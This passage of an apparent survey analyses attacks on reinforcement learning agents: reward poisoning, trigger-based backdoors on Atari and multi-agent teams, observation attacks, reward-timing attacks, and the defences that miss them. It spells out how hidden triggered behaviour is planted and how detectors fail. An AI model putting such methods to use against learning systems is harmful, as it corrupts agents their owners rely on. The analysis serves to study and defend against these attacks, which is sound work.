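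Attackers may have to trade attack success against performance on the normal task. *UNIDOOR* (2025) compares its trigger attack with earlier methods in 13 settings. The attack's success rate was at least 55% higher than that of two earlier methods, IDT and BadRL, and it reduced performance on the normal task by at most 4.5%. Comparing only normal performance would have favoured IDT and BadRL, even though they rarely succeeded.

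### A whole target policy

Rakhsha and colleagues tested whether a learner would adopt a complete policy. In the four-state chain, an attacker who changed only rewards kept the UCRL learner on the target policy. The extended version of their paper also uses a navigation task with nine states and two actions in each. An action works as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. As in the chain, the attacker alters only the steps on which the agent departs from the target policy.

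In the extended tests, Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked a Q-learning agent. The mismatch kept falling during training against UCRL but levelled off against Q-learning, because the Q-learning agent never stopped exploring and had an exploration rate of 0.001. If it picks one of the two actions at random once in every 1,000 steps, it will depart from the target policy about once in 2,000 steps. The attacker then has to falsify only about 500 steps in every million, but must continue for as long as the agent learns.

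These experiments show most clearly that an attacker can install an entire policy, but they used tabular learners in environments with four or nine states. In the extended tests, the attacker changed transitions as well as rewards, so those results do not show the effect of false rewards alone. Rakhsha and colleagues tested no defence. Xu and colleagues' action inducing attack pushes deep learners towards a complete policy, but for Hopper they report the agent's return, not how closely it followed that policy.

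### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic learner on six Atari games. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch and replaced the reward with 1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other.

The attack needs both rewards, 1 and −1, because an actor-critic learner reinforces only actions that earn more than its critic predicts. If every action on a patched screen earned 1, the critic would learn to predict 1, and no action would be reinforced over the others. With both rewards, if the agent takes the target action on half the patched screens, the critic predicts about 0. The target action then earns 1 more than predicted, and the other actions earn 1 less.

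Kiourti and colleagues compared two attackers. The weaker one changes only screens and rewards, as someone who supplies a tampered training environment could. The stronger one also replaces the agent's actions so that exactly half of them are the target action, as a company that trains agents for clients could. In an untargeted version, the attacker makes the agent act at random on patched screens and rewards every action with 1. The agent then learns to spread its choices over many actions whenever it sees the patch.

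Targeted attacks worked after the attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. With the patch on the screen, the agents took the target action 99 to 100% of the time. Untargeted attacks and smaller patches both required more altered states. The table shows the average number of game states before the agent lost a life in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle.

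| Training | With the patch | Without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack on screens, actions and rewards | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted attack on screens and rewards | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| No attack | 723 | 613 |

The ball takes about 20 states to leave the paddle and return, so the attacked agents usually missed it almost as soon as the patch appeared. Without the patch, they lasted at least as long on average as the unattacked agent. The figures in that column vary widely between trials, with standard deviations between 364 and 549, so the differences between them mean little.

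The figure of 0.025% makes the attack look smaller than it was. It amounts to 20,000 changes, whereas Xu and colleagues made only 12,000 on Hopper by altering 2% of steps, because training there was much shorter. The trigger does have an advantage. Clean training data never contain the patch, so they cannot contradict what the agent has learned about it. The false rewards also lie within the game's normal range, so clipping would not change them.

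Besides changing rewards, the attacker has to put the patch on the screen during training and again when the agent is in use. An attacker who could change only rewards would need a trigger that already occurs in the environment, such as a particular road sign.

### Looking for the trigger

Kiourti and colleagues tested two defences that other researchers had designed for image classifiers. One of them, activation clustering, takes the inputs that led to one action, groups them by the activity in the network's last layer, and looks for a group that the trigger produced. This method needs the training data. It failed because the patched screens were too few to form their own group. Even when they made up 10% of the sample, splitting it into two groups mixed them with clean screens. Splitting it into three separated them, but the researchers could tell only because they already knew which screens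 had the patch.

Neural Cleanse needs no training data. It searches for a small pattern that makes the network choose the same output whatever the input. On the Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor, it found a pattern close to the real patch, and Kiourti and colleagues concede that a defender could reasonably claim to have detected the attack. It found nothing useful on the agent with the untargeted backdoor, because that trigger does not force any single action. Kiourti and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about targeted attacks when they write in their abstract that existing defences are ineffective for reinforcement learning.

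They rejected a third method, spectral signatures, without testing it. This method removes statistically unusual training examples and retrains the network on the rest. Unlike a classifier, which can retrain on the correct labels, a game-playing agent has no list of correct actions, and sending it back to the environment might expose it to more poisoned screens.

Later attacks have used triggers that a search for a fixed patch would probably miss. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes one attack triggered by a sequence of observations and another triggered by certain moves from an opponent.

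### Triggers in teams

When several agents cooperate, an attacker may need to corrupt only one. *BehaviorGuard* describes two such attacks. MARNet combines a trigger with poisoned actions and falsified rewards, and One4All poisons the whole team by manipulating one agent's observations or rewards.

*A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack* shows how such a reward can work. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves the team's reward R alone until the trigger is complete, then replaces it for the corrupted agent with

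Rmax + Rmin − R,

where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a reward of 8 becomes 2. The false reward always stays within the normal range, unlike a flipped sign, and the agent remains a useful teammate when the trigger is absent.

Reversing a team's reward can give the corrupted agent a high false reward for a failure that its teammates caused, because the team's reward depends on everyone. The attack therefore adds a term for the agent's own influence on the others. To measure this, the simulator runs one step with the agent's normal action, returns to the same state, and runs the step again with the corrupted action while the teammates repeat theirs. Any systematic difference between the two runs must come from the corrupted agent.

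*BLAST* (2025) uses that influence to push the team toward failure. It collects examples of what agents observe when the team is failing, and rewards the corrupted agent for making its teammates' next observations more like those examples. The teammates' policies can be free of backdoors, so checking them would not reveal the attack. However, an attacker who has to rewind the environment must control a simulator, and someone intercepting rewards in a running system does not have that control.

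### Forcing an equilibrium through a dataset

The attacker can also give every agent false rewards. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that learn separately from a shared record of past play. The attacker edits the recorded rewards before the agents see them, and tries to make each agent's target action a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. An agent with a dominant strategy does not need to predict the others, so the attacker only has to assume that agents avoid actions that are always worse than some alternative.

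Their example is a game with two players and two actions. The first number in each cell is player 1's reward and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is already dominant for both players, so an attacker who wants them to choose it does not need to change anything. An attacker who treats each player as a lone learner might miss this. Suppose the dataset has nine records of each outcome in which the players chose different actions, and one record of each outcome in which they chose the same action. Player 1's average reward is then 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2, so a single-agent attack would change rewards unnecessarily to make action 1 look better.

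Suppose the attacker wants both players to take action 2, with a margin of 0.1. It can lower both rewards in the top left cell from 3 to 1.9 and raise both in the bottom right cell from 0 to 1.1. Action 2 then beats action 1 by 0.1 whatever the other player does. With one record of each outcome, the total change is 4.4. Both players choose action 2, and each earns a true reward of 0 instead of 3.

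Many offline learners allow for the uncertainty in a limited dataset, so the attacker must too. If the learner's estimate of each reward could be off by 0.2 in either direction, a gap of 0.1 between averages does not establish which action is better. The attacker has to put the lowest plausible value of the target action 0.1 above the highest plausible value of the alternative, which takes a gap of 0.5 between the averages. Wu and colleagues show that standard software can efficiently find the attack that does this with the smallest change to the rewards in a game of this kind. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the agents use.

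Wu and colleagues prove that the attacker can force the target policy on every kind of learner only if the dataset contains every combination of the agents' actions in every state. This condition is harder to meet with more agents. Ten agents with four actions each have 1,048,576 combinations in every state, and few real datasets would cover them all. Even with incomplete data, many learners might still adopt the target policy. Wu and colleagues knew of no defence against reward poisoning in this setting. They also noted that a well-meaning planner could use the same method to coordinate agents for their common benefit.

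### A few dishonest participants

In federated reinforcement learning, many agents learn the same task separately. Each trains on its own data for a while and sends its policy to a server, which combines the policies and sends the result back for the next round. The raw data never leave the agents, which protects privacy but prevents the server from checking the data.

Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker controls a few of the agents, perhaps by buying devices that take part in the system and feeding false signals to their sensors. The attacker sees only its own data and the policy the server sends to all agents. A budget limits how far the false data may differ from the true data in each local update.

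The honest agents dilute the attack. If nine of them each raise a parameter by 1 and the server takes a plain average, a single attacker must lower it by 9 just to stop it from rising. But the attacker can interfere in every round, and the honest agents start each new round from a policy that the attacker has already influenced.

Attacking actor-critic methods takes an extra step, because the server combines the critics as well as the policies. The attacker keeps a private critic and trains a public one to send to the server. It presumably needs the private one because the critic the server sends back reflects the attacker's false rewards.

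Ma and colleagues tested the attack against PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method on six standard control tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling a simulated two-legged robot. It lowered performance more than the simpler attacks they compared it with. Their general formulation includes a targeted attacker, who tries to move the combined policy closer to a target policy, but the method they describe in detail is untargeted. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a few participants can damage a shared policy than that they can choose what it does.

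The proposed defence gives each participant's policy credit according to its performance. This should help against participants whose policies are plainly bad, if the server can measure performance without relying on the same false rewards. But a policy with a hidden trigger would perform well and earn full credit.

### Attacks that choose their moment

Some of the best-known targeted attacks on deep learners alter observations rather than rewards. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked agents already trained on five Atari games. The attacker calculates pixel changes to make the network pick the wrong action, and changes each pixel by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 (under two of the 255 steps between black and white).

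Their strategically timed attack saves these changes for the steps that matter. In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, but loses the point when the ball is about to arrive. The attacker measures how much is at stake by the agent's own preferences,

c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability,

and attacks only when c(s) reaches a set threshold. For a DQN, it first converts the Q-values to probabilities. If the agent would move up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.02, c(s) is 0.88, and the attacker tries to make it move down. On average, attacking 25% of steps in this way did as much damage as attacking all of them.

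Attackers who falsify rewards also save effort by choosing a few decisive steps, but these may differ from the steps Lin and colleagues choose. Lin and colleagues attack when the agent is confident, because a wrong action then does the most damage. Tashman and Cherkaoui falsified rewards when the agent's two critics disagreed, which may be when a reward most influences what the agent learns. Confidence would be a poor guide early in training, when a network can strongly prefer an action for no good reason.

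The enchanting attack tries to lead the agent to a chosen state. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences of actions, uses a model that predicts future screens to find the 400 that should end nearest the target, and samples more sequences like them. It alters the screen so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state the agent reaches. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were worse. The researchers chose the targets by playing random actions from the starting point, so the results don't show that the attacker can lead the agent to every possible state.

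An attacker who controls rewards cannot steer an agent this directly, because a false reward has no effect until the agent learns from it. However, the new behaviour can persist after the attacker has left, whereas an agent with a fixed policy returns to normal as soon as the attacker stops altering its screen.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, came closer to reward poisoning by altering screens during training. Their victim was a DQN learning Pong. The attacker could change pixels but not the score, and did not know the victim's parameters. It worked as follows:

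1. Before the attack, it trained a network of its own to lose at Pong, which supplied the target policy.
2. During the attack, it trained a copy of the victim on the victim's experience.
3. At each step, it altered the next screen so that the copy gave its highest Q-value to the action that the losing policy would take.
4. It passed the altered screen to the victim, expecting the victim to make the same mistake.

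A DQN's learning target combines the reward with the estimated value of the next state. Reward poisoning changes the reward, but this attack changes the estimated value, so checking the rewards would not reveal it. The attack's last step depends on altered screens that mislead one network also misleading another. In a separate test, more than 70% of the screens that misled one network also misled a second one with a similar design.

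The attacked agent soon fell behind an unattacked one and kept losing. But the attacker was still altering screens while the researchers measured this, so the losses could have come from a bad policy the agent had learned, from mistakes the altered screens caused at the time, or from both. The attacker's goal was also only to make the agent lose, which an untargeted attack might have achieved just as well.

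Neither of these papers tested a defence. Behzadan and Munir judged the standard defences for image classifiers inadequate, and suggested that an agent could explore more when its performance drops. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence on a DQN that drives a simulated car on a highway. Altering the DQN's observations at every step cut its average reward from 30.63 to 5.87. The defence averages the outputs of three filters, one that adds random noise to each observation and two that rebuild it from its main features. This raised the reward to 18.38 and lowered the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.09, while no single filter raised the reward above 7.15. The attack did not account for the filters, so one that did might do more damage. The filters would not stop reward poisoning, because they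 process only observations.

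## Attacks on when rewards arrive

A timing attacker delays the agent's rewards so that the agent credits them to the wrong actions. Unlike the attackers described so far, it does not change the rewards themselves or what the agent sees.

### How a late reward misleads

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0. The agent is still exploring, so it picks each action with probability 1/2, whatever it did before. If an attacker delays every reward by one step, the learner credits each reward to the action after the one that earned it. Since the previous action was A half the time, both actions appear to be worth 0.5, and the learner can't tell them apart however long it trains.

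The uniform delay kept the learner from telling which action was better. Flipping the sign of A's reward is worse, because A then appears to be worth −1 while B still appears to be worth 0, so the learner prefers B, the worse action.

The uniform delay hides which action is better only because successive actions are independent. If the agent repeats its last action 90% of the time, A appears to be worth 0.9 and B 0.1, so the learner still ranks them correctly. If the agent strictly alternates between the two, each action receives the other's reward, and B appears to be worth 1.

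An attacker who chooses which rewards to delay can mislead even an agent that acts at random. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between action A, which always earns 1, and action B, which always earns 0. The attacker keeps two rewards in reserve, adds each new reward as the agent earns it, and then releases one. After A, it releases a 0 if it has one. After B, it releases a 1 if it has one. The number of 1s in reserve therefore rises by one with each A, up to two, and falls by one with each B, down to zero. In the long run, it is zero, one and two equally often. The attacker releases a 1 for A only when the reserve already holds two 1s, which is a third of the time, so A appears to be worth 1/3. By the same reasoning, B appears to be worth 2/3.

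Every reward in this attack is genuine. If the attacker always releases the oldest 0 or the oldest 1, no reward arrives more than three steps late. A larger reserve makes the attack stronger. With seven rewards in reserve, A appears worth 1/8 and B appears worth 7/8.

As the agent comes to prefer B, it earns fewer 1s, so the attacker has fewer to hand out. If the agent takes B 90% of the time, a reserve of two rewards makes A appear to be worth about 0.01 and B about 0.11. B still looks better, although the agent now earns only 0.1 per step. But the attack works only while the agent mixes A and B. If the agent takes A many times in a row, the reserve fills with 1s within two steps, and the attacker must then release a 1 for every further A.

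### Why checks on values and totals miss it

Suppose the four moves of an episode earn rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0, and an attacker delays each reward by two steps. The learner receives 0, 0, 0 and 1. The total and the number of times each value occurs are unchanged, so an owner who tracks either one per episode won't notice the attack.

Each update in a deep Q-network uses only the reward that arrives with the transition. If an attacker delays the reward for the second move until the fourth, the update credits the fourth move instead. The delay also lowers the discounted return. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the return from the start of the episode falls from 0.9 to 0.729.

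How much harm this does depends on the learner. A learner that credits every move with the episode's undiscounted total would be unaffected, because the total is the same. One that credits each move with all the rewards after it would still credit the second move for the reward, but would also credit the third and fourth, which did nothing to produce it.

To catch a delay, the owner has to compare each reward with the situation that produced it. In Pong, for example, the score appears on the screen, so an auditor could notice a point that reaches the learner several steps after the score changes. Checking totals does help if the attacker drops rewards or delays them beyond the end of an episode.

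### Experiments on Atari agents

Sarkar and colleagues tested timing attacks on agents learning Pong and Breakout. Their attacker, which controls the scheduler, stores each new reward, then either releases one stored reward to the learner or waits. In most tests, the attacker could delay a reward by up to eight steps before having to drop it.

The attacker uses its own deep Q-network to choose which reward to release, based on the latest transition, the contents of the store and the learner's Q-function. Training this network also requires a reward signal. The learner's final performance would be the natural choice, but it is known only after a long training run, so Sarkar and colleagues designed substitutes that the attacker can calculate at every step.

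For an untargeted attack, the substitute is

−Σ π′(a) Q(a),

where Q(a) is the learner's current Q-value for action a in the present state. The attacker predicts the learner's Q-values after the next update and converts them into probabilities π′(a), with higher Q-values giving higher probabilities. Suppose the learner rates two actions at 2 and 0. If the update changes nothing, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the attacker earns −1.76. If the update makes the two actions equally likely, it earns −1. It therefore gains by turning the learner away from whatever it currently rates highly. This is only a rough guide to real damage, because the learner's early ratings may be wrong, and turning it away from them could then help it.

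For a targeted attack, the attacker earns 1 if the update moves the learner's policy closer to the target policy and −1 if the update moves it further away. Sarkar and colleagues also tried a simple rule that needs no second network. In the states that matter to the attacker, the rule releases the highest reward in the store if the learner's top-rated action is one the attacker wants, and the lowest if it is not. In all other states, it releases a random stored reward. This closely resembles the two-action attack above, with the store as the reserve.

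The untargeted attacks prevented learning almost completely. The agent scored close to −21 in Pong, losing nearly every point, and close to 0 in Breakout, whereas agents that trained without an attack played well. The planning contributed almost nothing, since releasing stored rewards at random or delaying every reward by exactly eight steps did about as much damage. Raising the longest permitted delay to 16 steps made little difference. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail therefore needs only a way to delay its rewards, without reading the learner's memory.

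The attacks also ruined networks that had already learned to play. The networks' scores fell quickly as training continued under attack, and the simple attacks again worked as well as the planned one.

Eight steps is much shorter than the gap between points in Pong, but it may do so much harm because the ball has already left the screen when the reward arrives. The learner then has to attach rewards of 1 and −1 to screens that look nearly the same apart from the score, so the value it passes back to earlier moves is a blend of the two. This explanation is a guess, since Sarkar and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

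### Steering the agent with late rewards

In the targeted tests, the attacker tried to make the agent stand still. Sarkar and colleagues first trained a network without an attack and used it to pick the target states, where a good player would move. They then measured how often the attacked agent stood still in those states.

Here, planning made the targeted attacks much more successful than the random and fixed delays in both games, and their success rates rose during training. The success rates of the simple delays stayed level or fell slightly, and Sarkar and colleagues attribute the successes of these delays almost entirely to chance. The rule that releases the highest or lowest stored reward was also highly effective. Changing the longest permitted delay did not affect the success rate.

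These results show that an attacker can influence what an agent learns using only the agent's own rewards. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could teach it a complex skill. Standing still is a single action, and it is also likely to lose both games, so the targeted and untargeted attacks pushed the agent toward much the same behavior.

The survey by Wu and colleagues reports that the targeted attacks in these experiments succeeded in 75% of target states, and it calls the method Asynchronous Reward Injection. Neither the figure nor the name appears in the text of the original paper, which shows the success rates as curves and calls the two kinds of attack reward delay and reward shifting. The survey also describes the untargeted attacks as reducing agents to near-random play. That description is fair, since a random player also loses almost every point in Pong and breaks few bricks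 in Breakout.

### What a timestamp can and cannot do

Sarkar and colleagues then tested a basic defence, in which the system puts a secure timestamp on incoming sensor data and the learner rejects any reward older than the last one it received. The attacker can no longer shuffle rewards, but it can still drop some and shift the rest.

In the reward shifting attack, the attacker stores rewards until it has eight, drops up to four of the oldest, and releases the rest in their original order. The learner pairs rewards with its transitions in the order they arrive, so each drop shifts every later reward away from the action that earned it.

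The defence barely helped. The attacked agent still scored about −20 in Pong, and its score in Breakout stayed far below normal. The planned attack now did clearly more damage than shifting rewards at random, and the gap widened during training. Targeted shifting also succeeded more often than random shifting. Networks that already played well before the attack again lost their skill.

The defence failed because the learner used the timestamps only to check the order of the rewards. A learner could also use them to match each reward to its transition, however late the reward arrives, if both carry the time of the sensor reading used to calculate the reward. Gaps in the sequence would reveal dropped rewards. The system has to timestamp the sensor reading, not the finished reward, because a scheduler that delays the reward calculation would otherwise delay the timestamp too. Sarkar and colleagues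 did not test this kind of matching. They suggest hardware that keeps states and rewards synchronised, and leave open whether learners could be designed to depend less on exact timing.

### What honest delay costs a learner

Rewards often arrive late even without an attack. A customer may buy a product days after seeing an advertisement, and the seller may know only the total sales for each day. Theorists have studied such delays mainly in bandit problems, which, like the two-action example, have a single state and several actions.

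Delay does little lasting harm if each reward carries a label that shows which action earned it. The learner waits for the reward and then credits the right action. Liotet notes that this kind of delay slows learning but matters little for the agent's final performance. An earlier result by Joulani and colleagues puts a number on the cost for random delays. With K actions, T steps and an average delay of E[τ], regret is of order

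√(KT log T) + K E[τ].

With two actions and an average delay of 50 steps, the second term is 100 regardless of how many steps the agent runs.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, proved that delay adds regret of the same order when the rewards have no labels and the learner receives only the sum of whatever arrives at each step. The learner must be given the average delay and a limit on the longest delay that is not too large compared with √T. If it is given only the average, the delay term grows by a factor of log T. If the delays have no limit but the learner is given their variance, the bound gains an extra term, K times the variance.

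The method relies on repetition:

1. The learner takes one action many times in a row, then does the same with each of the others.
2. It averages the rewards that arrived during each action's runs.
3. It discards any action whose average trails the best by more than a set tolerance.
4. It halves the tolerance and starts again with longer runs.

Delays distort the reward total only at the edges of a run, because some rewards from the previous action arrive after the run starts and some from the current action arrive after it ends. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this changes the expected total for a run by at most the average delay. With an average delay of 50 steps and a run of 5,000 steps, the expected average reward for the run is off by at most 0.01.

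In simulations with two actions and 250,000 steps, this learner had higher regret than a learner with labelled rewards, but the ratio between their regrets settled at a constant.

Delayed rewards can be easier to learn from than corrupted ones, even when just as many of them are wrong. In the two-action example, a one-step delay makes the reward wrong on half of all steps. This amounts to a total corruption of T/2, which is too large for the bounds for corrupted rewards to be useful. Yet a learner that repeats its actions loses only a small fixed amount, because the rewards still contain all the information. If the attacker had instead flipped a random half of the rewards between 0 and 1, they would have contained no information about the actions for any learner to recover.

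### When an attacker chooses the delays

The proof by Pike-Burke and colleagues assumes that each delay is random and independent of the reward. The rewards that arrive after a run has ended are then typical of that run's action, and about as many late rewards arrive during the run from earlier runs. An attacker can break both patterns by holding back action A's high rewards and releasing them during action B's run. It can also lengthen delays at will, so the learner can't rely on an average delay. The term K E[τ] therefore doesn't measure how much reward the learner could lose in an attack.

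Liotet describes work by Lancewicki and colleagues that relaxes part of this assumption by letting the delay depend on the reward. For example, a shop may learn of sales at once but of refunds a month later. A learner that averaged only the rewards received so far would overestimate products that customers often return. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that the delay still adds a term to the learner's regret, which depends on how long the learner must wait to receive a given share of the rewards.

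Repeating an action may offer some protection even against an attacker. Pike-Burke and colleagues point out that if no delay exceeds d steps, the sum of the rewards that arrive during a run of one action differs from the sum the agent earned in it by at most d. This limit depends only on the longest delay, so it holds even if an attacker picks the delays, as long as no reward is dropped. In the two-action example, no reward was more than three steps late, so if the agent had taken A 100 times and then B 100 times, the attacker could have moved each average by at most 0.03. Pike-Burke and colleagues use this argument for random delays and do not prove a bound for an attacker, but it suggests that a learner that knows the longest possible delay could withstand a timing attack on a bandit problem.

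Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, came closer to modelling an attacker. An adversary sets the loss of every action at every step, and may split each loss into pieces that arrive over d + 1 consecutive steps. The learner sees only the sum of the pieces that arrive at each step. The table shows how regret grows, omitting constants and logarithms, with examples for 10 actions, a maximum delay of d = 8 and a million steps.

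| Feedback | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | √(KT) | 3,200 |
| Delay, with labels | √((d + K)T) | 4,200 |
| Delay in pieces, without labels | √((d + 1)KT) | 9,500 |

Without labels, the delay multiplies the regret, by a factor of three in this example. Labels remove most of that increase. The bound in the last row can't be improved by more than a logarithmic factor, because Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a matching lower bound.

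Their learner also repeats each action for a block of at least 2d + 1 steps and uses only the feedback from the end of the block. It ends the blocks at random times because otherwise the adversary could place large losses at the start of every block, where the learner ignores them. This protection requires the adversary to fix all the losses, and how it splits them, before learning begins. An attacker who watches the learner and reacts to it, as Sarkar and colleagues' attacker does, can see when a new block has started.

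Most of these methods also need to know the longest delay. *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019), a paper on random rewards that arrive in arbitrary pieces, leaves open the case of a learner that does not know this delay exactly. Wang, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback*, removed this requirement and also allowed the adversary to react to the learner, but the regret of their method grows faster. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues put it at order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T.

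### Delay in environments with many states

An agent in a Markov decision process can't keep repeating one action in one state, because its actions move it to other states. Delay still does little harm if each reward is labeled with the step it came from. Liotet reports that Howson and colleagues found that, for a range of standard algorithms, delay mostly adds a term to the regret proportional to the length of the delay.

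The problem is much harder without full labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) studies an intermediate case, in which the learner knows which state each reward came from but not which action. A website's owner might know how much visitors spent on computers but not which computer advertisements led to the sales.

Their learner keeps its policy fixed for long periods. During each period, it takes only one action in any given state, so knowing the state is enough to identify the action. Rewards from earlier periods still leak in, but the total leak for each state is at most d, a number that is no larger than the longest delay. With S states and A actions, the regret is of order

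DS√(AT) + d(SA)³,

where D is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The delay again adds a term instead of multiplying the regret.

That term is very large, however. With 10 states, 4 actions and d = 8, the delay term, including its constants and logarithms, is about 318 million for a run of a million steps. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can hardly exceed a million in such a run, so the bound is uninformative. The delay term alone exceeds the number of steps until training passes roughly 750 million. The theorem shows that the harm from delay eventually becomes negligible, but not that it is small in a run of practical length.

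The method fails if the rewards have no labels, because rewards from different states then mix within every period. The guarantee is also lost if the owner underestimates d. The proof assumes that rewards from different steps are independent, including in how they spread over time, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who decides how long to hold one reward after seeing others.

None of these theorems covers a deep Q-network, which is not designed to handle delayed rewards. It changes its action from step to step and credits the reward that arrives with each transition to the action in that transition. This is probably why a delay that should do little harm to a learner built for delays stopped Sarkar and colleagues' agents from learning.

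### Value and timing attacks compared

The two kinds of attack differ in almost every respect that matters to a defender.

| | Value attack | Timing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to change rewards or falsify their source | A way to hold back messages or reorder tasks |
| Information destroyed | The true reward | The link between a reward and its action |
| Useful checks | Range limits, recalculation of rewards | Step numbers, arrival times, recalculation of rewards |
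| Main remedy | A second source of reward data, or robust learning | Matching each reward to its step |
| Evidence | Many proofs and experiments | One set of attack experiments, and theory mostly about honest delay |

**Access.** An attacker that changes reward values needs write access. Tashman and Cherkaoui's attacker has to subtract its penalty before the agent normalizes the reward. The attacker in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) needs more access, since it edits the states, actions and rewards of finished episodes before the learner trains on them. An attacker that delays rewards may only need to slow a connection. Encryption would not stop it, because it can delay messages it cannot read. A digital signature would stop anyone from altering the reward on its way to the learner, but it prevents delay only if it also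 covers the step number and the learner checks that number. The attacker needs to read the learner's Q-function only if it wants to plan its delays.

An owner who discovers a timing attack can often undo it. If the rewards carry reliable step numbers, a program can return them to the correct steps and the owner can retrain the agent on the corrected data. After a value attack, the true rewards are lost unless the owner kept another copy or can recalculate them from recorded states. The same is true of any rewards dropped in a timing attack.

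**Detection.** Limits on the range of rewards catch crude value attacks. Rathbun and colleagues observe that earlier trigger attacks fail under such limits because they gave the agent rewards far outside the environment's natural range, but this isn't true of all of them, since the attack on Atari agents by Kiourti and colleagues used only 1 and −1. Rathbun and colleagues designed their own attack to stay within the limits, and a timing attack does so automatically. An owner could look for a timing attack by checking how well the rewards fit the states of a few steps earlier. If every reward is eight steps late, the fit should be best at a lag of eight. Selective delays would be harder to find this way because they have no single lag.

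A defence against false rewards may not stop delayed ones, and vice versa. Accurate timestamps don't reveal that a reward's value is false, and a filter for outlying values doesn't detect delays. Even when each reward is matched to the correct step, the learner has to decide how long to wait for it. If it waits indefinitely, an attacker can halt training by withholding a single reward. If it discards transitions whose rewards arrive too late, the attacker can choose which ones it discards. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while action B always gives 0.4. An attacker who makes half of A's 1s miss the deadline lowers A's apparent average from 0.5 to 0.33, and the learner switches to B. The owner's best evidence of the attack is that a quarter of A's rewards are missing.

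The evidence for timing attacks is narrower than the evidence for value attacks, which includes proofs for small environments and experiments with many deep learners. Timing attacks have support from only two Atari games and one family of algorithms. Simple delays did so much damage in those tests that the basic result is unlikely to be an accident, but it may not carry over to every learner. Sarkar and colleagues did not test PPO, which would still credit the right action with about 61% of a reward that arrives eight steps late if γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. A short delay might therefore hurt PPO much less than it hurts a deep Q-network, although PPO would also credit the actions in between.

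## Corrupted rewards in fixed datasets

An offline learner trains on records that others have collected, such as a hospital's treatment histories or the driving logs of a fleet of cars, and does not act in the environment while it learns. An attacker who wants to corrupt its rewards has to edit the dataset before training starts. The company that supplied the data or the people who rated the recorded behaviour could do this.

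The attacker can study the whole dataset at leisure and train policies on it, but can change the rewards only once. The owner then trains on private machines with an algorithm the attacker may not know, and the attacker cannot respond to what the learner does.

The attacker also cannot change which actions the data contain. Online attacks often needed little total change to the rewards because the agent soon stopped taking the penalized actions. In the earlier two-action example, a total change of 50 was enough to mislead the agent over 10,000 steps. In a stored dataset of 10,000 steps, with each action in half the records, the attacker would have to lower all 5,000 rewards for the good action by 0.5, for a total of 2,500.

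The fixed dataset also limits the learner, which cannot try a suspicious action again to see what it really earns.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every reward in standard datasets with a wrong one and found that offline algorithms often learned good policies anyway. In separate tests, they set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, most of them on data from D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots, and Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

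D4RL groups its data by the policy that produced them. Random data come from an untrained policy, medium data from a partly trained one and expert data from a well-trained one. Medium-replay data contain the medium policy's experience during training, and medium-expert data combine the medium and expert sets. The table shows average scores for ATAC, one of five algorithms in the study, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

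| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, expert | 107.1 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

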